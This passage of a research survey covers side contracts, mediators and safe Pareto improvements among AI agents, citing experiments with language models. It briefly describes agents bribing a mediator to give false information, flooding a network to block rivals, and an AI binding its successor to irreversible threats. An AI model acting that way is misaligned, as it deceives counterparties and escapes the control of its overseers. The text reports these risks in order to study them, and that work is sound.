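Even free bargaining may not lead to an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied players who can make each other binding offers before a game, such as a promise to pay another player a set amount for taking a certain action. In their model, the players know each other's payoffs, contracting costs nothing and a court enforces every offer.

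In the main example, two people face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can give up 5 to contribute to a shared good. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and a second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

One pair of offers seems to solve it. Each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player who stops contributing gets 4 but still owes the other player 2, so gains nothing.

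However, the first player can do better by offering to pay the second player 1.1 for every contribution, including the first player's own. The first player would then lose an extra 1.1 by contributing, which helps commit it to not contributing. The table shows the payoffs if the second player keeps its original offer, with the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player contributes | Second player does not |
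|---|---|---|
| First player contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| First player does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first player is better off not contributing, whatever the second does. The second player then contributes, because a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. The first player's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

Either player can do this, and each can cancel the other's offers by promising matching payments in return. Each can therefore secure almost 3. No outcome gives both players that much, because the highest possible total is 4. Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient and that the players choose randomly between offers.

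The result depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, a player can secure almost 4 by defecting and paying the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. For both players to get that much, their payoffs would have to total about 8, but mutual cooperation yields only 6. If the payoff for defecting alone were 4 instead of 5, each player could secure only about 3, and mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium outcome.

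Side payments can even ruin a good outcome that players could reach without them. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the players can get 2 each in equilibrium, but each also has a favourite outcome that pays it 3 and the other nothing. A player can promise to pay the other a large sum if it doesn't make the choice that leads to its favourite outcome, and add a small reward for the other's cooperation. It can then expect almost 3. Since both players can do this, the outcome of 2 each is no longer an equilibrium. This game had no failure to repair, so the harm comes entirely from the ability to contract.

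### More players and different rules

These problems are easier to avoid with three or more players. Suppose one player promises to pay each of the others 100 if it defects. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the promise by offering to pay the 100 back. If there are two, either would have to pay 200 to cancel it, after receiving only 100. This makes the promise much harder to undo, so players can use such promises to commit to cooperating.

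Jackson and Wilkie prove that three or more players can sustain any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party that has no stake in the game and holds their deposits. But every equilibrium of the original game, including mutual defection, remains an equilibrium. If all the players but one can coordinate their offers, they can jointly cancel the remaining player's promises, and in many cases the inefficiency returns.

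The same contracts can help a cartel. Two sellers that set prices can each promise to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts that rival. Undercutting then brings no gain, so both can charge the monopoly price. If sellers choose quantities instead, two cannot sustain a monopoly this way, but three identical sellers can.

Taking turns to make offers does not solve the two-player problem as long as each player can respond to the other, although *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow more efficiency, in one sense, than simultaneous ones. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that the players could sign a joint contract that rules out further contracts between them. The players would still have to agree on that contract, and each would bargain knowing what it could get by making its own offers if the talks failed.

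### Contracts between learning agents

Competing offers can't arise if only one agent can propose a contract. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used this rule with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward they get for each action.

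They proved that if the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts and everyone can see the full state of the game, every equilibrium without empty threats produces the highest possible total reward. They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. In Cleanup, apples grow only if a river is clean, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it, so a contract pays them for each piece of rubbish they remove. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars loses 100 in reward for each moment of delay while each car loses 1, and the ambulance can pay the cars to let it pass.

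In the two simpler games, agents with contracts earned far more in total than agents trained without them or agents that could only give each other gifts. In the other three, standard training sometimes failed because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents practise with random contracts first. These agents did at least as well as a single controller that chose everyone's actions, except in Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and agents trained separately did best.

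A high total payoff can be divided unequally. In theory, the proposer takes the entire gain and leaves the other agents no better off than without a contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, the proposer can offer a contract that secures mutual cooperation in return for a signing fee of just under 2. The other agent accepts because it ends up with slightly more than the 1 it would otherwise get. The proposer gets almost 5, so being the proposer is worth almost 4.

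The theorem therefore settles the bargaining by assuming that a specified agent makes the offer and that the others can't make counter-offers or bind themselves to reject high fees. If both agents could claim the right to propose, they would have as much reason to fight over that right as over the terms.

Sharing the right to propose contracts can bring back inefficiency. Christoffersen and colleagues show that an agent may choose a wasteful contract now because it will strengthen the agent's position when another agent makes the next proposal. They suggest that designers who want a fairer division limit the size of transfers, though this may lower the total reward. The researchers also wrote most of each contract. In Cleanup, for example, the agents chose only the price per piece of rubbish and did not have to agree on what to measure or how to divide the bill.

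Another approach lets a separate party offer the payments. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this can maximise total reward in social dilemmas with little change to the agents' own rewards. It also proposes small extra payments to discourage deviation, which may help when the agents have learned imperfectly and the original contract leaves them almost indifferent between complying and deviating.

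### Contracts and mediators among language models

Language models can read and write contracts without training for each game. *CoopEval* tested six models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other's.

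After voting on the proposed contracts, the players decided whether to accept the winning one. In other sessions, they proposed and voted on mediators instead. A mediator plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, and can cooperate only if all the players have delegated.

On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism, 0.70 with mediators, and 0.80 with contracts. The table shows each model's score.

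| Model | Average payoff with mediators | Average payoff with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With contracts, both versions of Gemini earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, so the extra must have come from other players. Claude was sometimes too generous, although its average is very uncertain. In a simulation where users switched to more successful models, the average payoff rose to almost 1 with either mechanism. This suggests that much of the remaining loss came from the weaker models.

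Contracts also introduced a difficulty in the stag hunt, where they were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to solve the coordination problem. The researchers suspect that contracts are too complicated for less capable models, and that this may matter more in complex games.

These results are good evidence that contracts can overcome social dilemmas among language models, but weaker evidence that contracts prevent disputes over terms. The players knew all the payoffs, and negotiating did not reduce their payoffs. A random draw settled tied votes, so two players could not hold out for years as Fearon's states did.

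### When neither side knows the other's limit

A proposer who does not know what the other side will accept may ask for too much. Suppose supplying some data costs a seller 30, and the buyer is equally likely to value it at 50 or 100. If the seller asks for 50, the buyer always accepts and the seller gains 20. If the seller asks for 100, the buyer accepts half the time and the seller gains 35 on average. The seller therefore asks for 100, and half the time the two miss a deal that would have benefited both. Letting the buyer propose solves this problem if the buyer knows the seller's cost, because the seller will always accept an offer slightly above 30.

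In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides have private information, no bargaining procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade takes place. Their theorem assumes that the buyer's and seller's possible valuations overlap, that either side can walk away, and that no outsider subsidises the trade.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, they would trade 50 per cent of the time, and the average gain would be 16.7. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. That happens 28 per cent of the time, and the average gain is 14.1.

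A buyer can lower the price by understating the data's value, and a seller can raise it by overstating the cost. To make honesty worthwhile without losing any trades, a procedure would have to give each side the whole gain from the trade. The buyer would pay only the seller's cost, the seller would receive the data's full value to the buyer, and an outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages 16.7.

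Better enforcement can't recover the missing trades, because the two sides never sign a contract in those cases. But enforcement still raises their average gain from 0 to 14.1 if they could not trade at all without it. The loss can disappear if the range of possible buyer values doesn't overlap the range of possible seller costs. If the value is always above 60 and the cost always below 40, both sides gain from trading at a fixed price of 50, although they may still argue for a better one.

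### What the contract leaves out

Two sides that sign a contract may still have to bargain later, because they can't write a rule for every situation. Suppose a supplier has to spend 30 adapting software that will then be worth 50 to one customer and nothing to anyone else. If the two can't describe the finished version precisely enough to set a price in advance, they have to agree on one after the supplier has spent the 30. An even split of the 50 gives the supplier 25, so it loses 5. A supplier that foresees this will turn down the work, even though the project would have produced a total gain of 20. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

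In the 1980s and 1990s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied ownership as a partial remedy for the hold-up problem. The owner of an asset can decide how to use it in any situation the contract does not cover. If the supplier depends on a machine the customer owns, for example, selling the machine to the supplier strengthens the supplier's position in later negotiations. The customer may then become less willing to invest in anything that depends on the machine. Ownership can therefore move the problem from one side to the other.

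Renegotiation can also weaken penalties. Suppose two agents each deposit 10 under a contract that destroys both deposits if either cheats. Once one has cheated, both would rather have their money back, so they have reason to cancel the penalty. An agent that expects this has less to fear from cheating. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a payment from one agent to the other avoids this problem, since cancelling it would hurt the recipient. But the recipient then has a reason to accuse the other of breaking the contract.

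The wording of a contract affects how easily the sides can settle such accusations. If the two farms that share underground water agree on a quota in litres, a meter can show whether they kept to it, but the quota may be far too high in a drought. A promise to pump only "a sustainable amount" allows for the weather, but two honest farmers can disagree about whether one of them has broken it. The agents trained by Christoffersen and colleagues never faced this choice, because the simulation measured their actions perfectly and made every transfer automatically.

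### Who runs the contract

Software can also make automatic payments outside a simulation. On some blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together, agents can lock money into a program called a smart contract. The program pays out when certain conditions are met, so neither side has to trust the other to pay. But the agents still depend on whoever runs the system. Real intermediaries often have a stake in the outcome and choices to make, unlike the neutral third party in Jackson and Wilkie's theory.

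*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how people exploit this position on blockchains, where millions to billions of dollars are at stake. A block producer decides which pending transactions to add to the record and in what order. It can see other agents' transactions, simulate their effects, and insert its own immediately before or after them. Blockchain researchers call the resulting profit maximal extractable value.

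Suppose an exchange program holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. An agent orders $1,000 worth of tokens and would normally receive 90.9. The block producer sees the order and first buys $500 worth for itself, getting 47.6 tokens and raising the price. The agent now receives only 82.8 tokens. The block producer then sells its tokens for $597, a profit of $97 before fees. The exchange program ran exactly as written, and nobody broke a contract.

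The agent could set a minimum of 90 tokens for the order. This would prevent the loss, but the order might then fail whenever the price rose for some other reason.

An auctioneer can use the same kind of advantage. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. An auctioneer who can see both can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 39 more.

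Mediators for AI agents could be open to similar abuse. Some methods for getting agents to cooperate require each agent to know how the others' programs work. Companies may not want to reveal this, so they might ask a mediator to confirm it privately. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could bribe the mediator to give false information, and that no single agent would have the evidence to prove it. As with the central enforcers of punishment discussed earlier, the agent would only need to bribe one party. Users can also exploit an honest mediator by misreporting what they have seen or what they want, so that it carries out a contract based on false information.

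Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete to be the proposer, since the proposer can take almost all of the gains. An agent might flood the network with traffic to keep rivals' commitments from reaching the mediator. The agents would then be competing over access to the system that runs the contract instead of over the contract's terms.

Cryptography offers some protection, because an operator can prove mathematically that it ran a program correctly without revealing everything about the program. In 2023, such proofs worked for neural networks as large as GPT-2, an early, small language model, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. The proofs also can't show that the information an agent entered was true. Most systems in 2023 instead assumed that operators were honest, monitored them and penalised any cheating they found. This works poorly when a single breach can be worth far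 more than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance to cause a loss of $20 million.

If agents stop trusting mediators, they may go back to predicting each other from past behaviour. Their programs would stay private and there would be no mediator to bribe, but Sun and colleagues warn that the agents could lose some of the gains from coordination that led them to use a mediator.

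## Remedies designed to leave no new failure behind

Commitment devices, contracts and mediators all give agents an ability that they can also use for other purposes. Some researchers have looked for remedies without this drawback. One candidate is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the parties' original strategies were.

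The idea began with surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a blog post a year later. This history comes from *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, an overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a general theory in 2022.

### What "safe" means

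In Chicken, the two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. This prevents a crash, but a driver who is sure the other would have swerved would be trading a certain win for an even chance of winning. If both drivers are sure the other would swerve, neither will agree to the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a driver might also pretend to be sure to get better terms.

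In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, each person sends a representative to play a game, and the people can jointly change the game beforehand. The theory takes the representatives' way of playing as given, but nobody has to know what it is or predict who would have won the original game. It assumes only that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The new game is a safe improvement if each possible result is at least as good for everyone as the matching result in the original game, and at least one result is better for someone.

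Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession. The drivers agree to replace this game with what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write determines which actions and payments they must carry out, under commitments made in advance. The table lists the first driver's payoff first.

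| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first driver dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second driver dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes, and the first gets 8 and gives 3 of it to the second. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each averages −2.

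Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same decision as before. In both games, a driver does better by daring only if the chance that the other driver dares is below 1/6. The drivers can disagree about who would have won or who deserves to win, and still both prefer the token game.

The 2025 paper *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* applies this reasoning to someone who chooses a game for others to play. It shows that one game can be safely better than another even if each has several equilibria and nobody knows which one the players will reach.

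An improvement can be safe for the players and still harm other people. Suppose two sellers agree that whenever they would have started a price war, they will simulate one and keep their real prices high. Both sellers gain, but their customers lose the low prices. The theory protects customers only if it includes them as players.

### Harmless threats and simulated wars

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent to draw threats away from the things its principal values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatener, Alice, who wants something from Bob and deals with his AI agent. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier threat game. Bob has 100 units and Alice demands 40. If the agent refuses, she will spend 10 on advertisements that make Bob lose 60.

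Before Alice makes any threat, Bob gives his agent a new goal, which Alice must be able to verify. The agent must treat Alice burning 10 units of her own money and her spending them on the advertisements as equally bad. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If it gives in, she gets the 40 units as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses 10 units and Bob keeps all 100 of his instead of 40.

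When both threats cost the same, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making it slightly cheaper for her, for example by having the agent respond to a threat to burn 9 units as it would to a threat to spend 10 on advertisements. Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertisement threat, but this would change how it treats a threatener who has never heard of surrogate goals.

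Bob's agent could instead commit to refusing every threat, the defence described earlier, but that would take away Alice's chance of getting the 40 units. A surrogate goal doesn't change her chance of success, so it makes failed threats less harmful but doesn't prevent extortion.

Simulated conflict works when both sides might do real damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory but could instead hold a lottery, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would cost each side 20, and one side would win 60 per cent of the time. War gives that side an average of 40 and the other 20, while the lottery gives them 60 and 40. Both sides have to trust the estimate of their chances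 in a war, but they do not have to agree on who should own the territory.

Programs can do something similar by renegotiating. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If they clash, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they switch to it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could both propose to fight for control without the device, which would still be a conflict but a less destructive one.

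### Cheaper conflict and bolder demands

Making conflict less harmful can encourage agents to risk it. In the commit-or-wait game with a demand of 60, two agents who both commit get nothing. Suppose simulated conflict gives each of them 30 instead. If they still commit 20 per cent of the time, their average payoff rises from 48 to 49.2.

However, committing is now less risky. If *p* is the chance that the other agent commits, committing and waiting pay the same when

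60(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*

This gives *p* = 0.5, so each agent commits half the time.

| | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash pays nothing | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| A clash pays 30 and agents commit as before | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |
| A clash pays 30 and agents adjust | 50% | 25% | 45 |

The remedy makes clashes less damaging but so much more frequent that both agents end up worse off than without it. The extra clashes are a displaced failure, because the agents risk them only when conflict does little damage. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take less care.

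The token game avoids this by changing the other payoffs in proportion, using the value that the drivers gain when the second one concedes. The commit-or-wait game has no spare value to use, because the agents already share all 100 units unless they clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that no token game can safely improve on it, even if the agents can pay each other.

They propose getting around this with an outsider's help. The agents would first make their choices on paper. If both wrote "commit", they would cooperate to obtain the 100 units but give them all to the outsider, so each would still get nothing. An outsider who expects this to happen 4 per cent of the time should be willing to pay up to 4 units for the arrangement. Sharing that payment would raise the agents' average payoff from 48 to 50 without making a clash more attractive.

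But under this remedy the outsider gains 100 units if the agents clash, and so has a reason to provoke a clash if it can influence them. The agents could also raise the price by committing, before the sale, to choices that make a clash more likely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that neither happens.

The solution for surrogate goals and simulated conflict is to keep demands from rising. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would make if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would make if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

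Suppose an agent expects most others to accept simulated conflict, so it commits half the time against everyone. It satisfies participation independence because it treats other agents the same whether or not they take part. But it violates foreknowledge independence because it would have committed only 20 per cent of the time if it had known the other side would refuse. If it meets an agent that refuses and commits 20 per cent of the time, the chance of a real clash is 10 per cent instead of 4. The refusing agent's average payoff is 42 instead of 48.

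Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. In the simplest setting, participation independence and some assumptions about agents' beliefs are enough to make each side want to take part. But foreknowledge independence also protects agents that stay out, as the example shows.

Both conditions may be hard to enforce. Once Bob knows that Alice will only burn money, a refusal doesn't hurt him, so he has a reason to choose a more stubborn agent. Alice may then go back to threatening him with advertisements. If his agent still refuses, he may suffer the damage that the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent. Bob may also end up with stubborn agents without planning to, if he tries several and keeps the ones that earn the most.

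The same thing could happen with human representatives. Two firms might agree to settle failed negotiations cheaply but pay their lawyers as though each failure had led to an expensive lawsuit. This would give the lawyers a reason to bargain as before, but it would also encourage the firms to hire more aggressive ones.

The objection is weaker when an agent adopts a surrogate goal first and then makes all later bargaining decisions itself. The agent does care about the burnt money, so it has no reason to act as if refusing had no downside. If Bob instead sets the demands before adding the goal, he chooses them without having a stake in the harmless threats.

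### Getting every side to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when each side would choose to take part. In their model, players submit programs that can read each other. Each player picks the program that seems best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program. In one example, two AI assistants have to choose one of three meeting times. The first gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

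They proved that a player never expects to do worse by adding a renegotiation step, provided the player is certain that the other won't punish it for doing so. If the other program doesn't accept the proposal, both play as they would have anyway. If it accepts, both do at least as well. For example, the two assistants could fall back on the third meeting time.

The players may disagree about which improvement to make, and then they face the bargaining problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. For example, after failing to agree on a territory, one side might accept only a lottery with even odds while the other insists on a 60 per cent chance of winning it.

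DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists several outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both players. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to list outcomes that guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient agreement. A player doesn't risk a worse deal by offering this, because the other side gets no more than it would by giving in completely.

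In the threat game, this guarantees the target 60 and the threatener 0, compared with 40 and −10 if the threatener does the damage. In the meeting example, it guarantees each principal 1. It is less useful when two agents divide 100 units and one could get everything, because an agent that gave in completely would get nothing, so the guarantee is no better than a deadlock. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to improve on the guaranteed payoffs, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

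The guarantee can also encourage bolder demands. In the commit-or-wait game, the worst efficient outcome gives an agent 40, so suppose the guarantee gives each agent 40 after a clash. Committing is then never worse than waiting, and is better if the other agent might wait. If both agents adjust, they always commit and get 40 each, less than the 48 they averaged without the guarantee. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the other side won't become more aggressive in response to the offer.

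The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni leads the research on this subject, acknowledges that the current algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in the required way, including one that has raised its demands. Offering the fallback only to programs that haven't raised their demands should help, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed this.

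To estimate how often the selection problem arises, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 options. They compared several ways to improve on these games, including jointly changing the representatives' goals.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
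|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the representatives' goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make safe improvements about five times as common, although in most of the added games only one player can gain. They also increase the number of games in which players can disagree about which improvement to choose. If they can't agree, they play the original game, so the disagreement need not leave them worse off unless arguing itself harms them. The calculation is more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would work, because real conflicts are not random games and it assumes that players know how much each improvement is worth to the other.

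Agents may also refuse to take part because doing so could expose them to higher demands. An agent has little reason to bargain harder against those who accept safe improvements if it would lose the fallback by doing so. But an agent that doesn't use these methods might base its demands on a crude signal, such as whether the other agent uses them at all, and demand more from any agent that does.

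Verification is another difficulty. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each agent can check how the other's program would have responded to a different program, which is hard to do with a large neural network. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for improvements that use commitments agents can check afterwards. Checking is easier with a token game, because everyone can see what the players wrote down and whether they then acted as promised. But checking afterwards doesn't make anyone comply. In the Chicken example, the first driver could keep all 8 units after the second concedes, so the second needs some way to enforce the payment of 3.

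### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same amount.

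The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on examples in which it responded to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats.

Another method, called scaffolding, used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the message as an ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This kept the model from refusing just because it knew the threat was harmless. In a fourth method, the researchers also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

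They sampled each model's response to each scenario 20 times, then calculated the average squared difference between how often it gave in to surrogate threats and how often the unmodified model gave in to ordinary ones. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original behaviour, scaffolding was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so scaffolding produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

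An agent with a surrogate goal should not start pursuing it when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the models' decisions.

| Method | Change in the chance of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
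| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little effect on how models responded to ordinary threats. They generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The simple prompt was less reliable in both cases. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. Scaffolding had the fewest side effects overall, since it leaves a message unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat.

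These models are more than two years old. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before they could test surrogate goals. Some models initially refused every threat, so they would have treated both kinds of threat the same even without a surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

The experiments show that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but not whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat or demand more. The models could only give in or refuse. A real agent might also call the police or run advertisements of its own, and the matching responses to a harmless threat are harder to identify.

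### Testing for commitments that rule out improvements

An AI system can rule out a safe improvement before anyone has considered it. For example, it might bind its successor to carry out every threat exactly as stated, so that the successor could never accept a harmless substitute. Its developers could also cause the problem, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a conflict left the system unable to contact any humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal.

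The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when an AI system cannot reach humans, and expects this to add very little risk. But the system might wrongly treat some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, so the exception could weaken the rule.

In April 2026, the Center published a plan to test current models for behaviour that could block safe improvements. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for one. They would also check whether models suggest a safe improvement when it would clearly help, understand what makes it safe, and reason correctly about whether others would accept it. Another test would check whether models look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment, if they have the time and tools.

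The researchers plan to start with conversations and then study negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. After that, they would use more realistic simulations, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy. They also want to see whether models do better after reading material about safe improvements.

Training models to avoid these mistakes could make them too reluctant to commit themselves, which might delay the commitments that a safe improvement requires. The Center therefore intends to look for clear errors instead of discouraging commitments in general. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for the tests and says which behaviour he considers clearly bad.

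The Center on Long-Term Risk expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much tests of current models will reveal about later ones. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) said that the Center had posted a short report on its first tests and was building a benchmark to measure how well models understand safe improvements, but that a shortage of researchers was slowing the work.

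### Developing some abilities before others

Another approach, differential development, is to advance AI abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion or collusion, and to delay those that do the opposite. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends this in general terms, and the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to apply it to commitments. Unlike a safe improvement, this policy doesn't need two rivals to accept the same arrangement, but developers have to predict how agents will use each ability.

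To make that prediction, researchers would need to test the same agents with and without an ability in several kinds of situations. Most of the experiments described earlier covered only one kind. *CoopEval* tested contracts mainly in social dilemmas, where they helped, while Fonseca and Normann tested communication in markets where sellers could use it only against buyers. Neither study shows whether the ability it tested does more good than harm overall.

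The answer also depends on how often each situation arises. A commitment device adds 4 units in total when it resolves the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. In the threat game, a clash between two committed agents destroys 70 units. If one target in ten has bound itself to refuse, the device destroys an average of 7 units per threat. If the units are comparable, the device would have to resolve at least 1.75 Prisoner's Dilemmas for every threat it makes possible to offset this loss. That figure leaves out the 40 units that each successful threat takes from its target.

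Tests would need to run long enough for agents to adapt. In the commit-or-wait game, researchers might measure a gain from 48 to 49.2 in a short trial of simulated conflict, but a fall to 45 in a longer one. They would also have to include agents without the new ability and people outside the group, such as a cartel's customers.

Delaying an ability achieves little if other developers will soon build it anyway, so its expected arrival date matters too. It may also be hard to advance one ability without advancing others, since a model that reasons better about safe improvements may also reason better about threats. For now, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to keep its benchmark internal and not give it to AI companies as a training target, because it is concerned about advancing general reasoning skills that people could misuse. This reduces the risk, but those companies then can't use the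 benchmark to check their own models.
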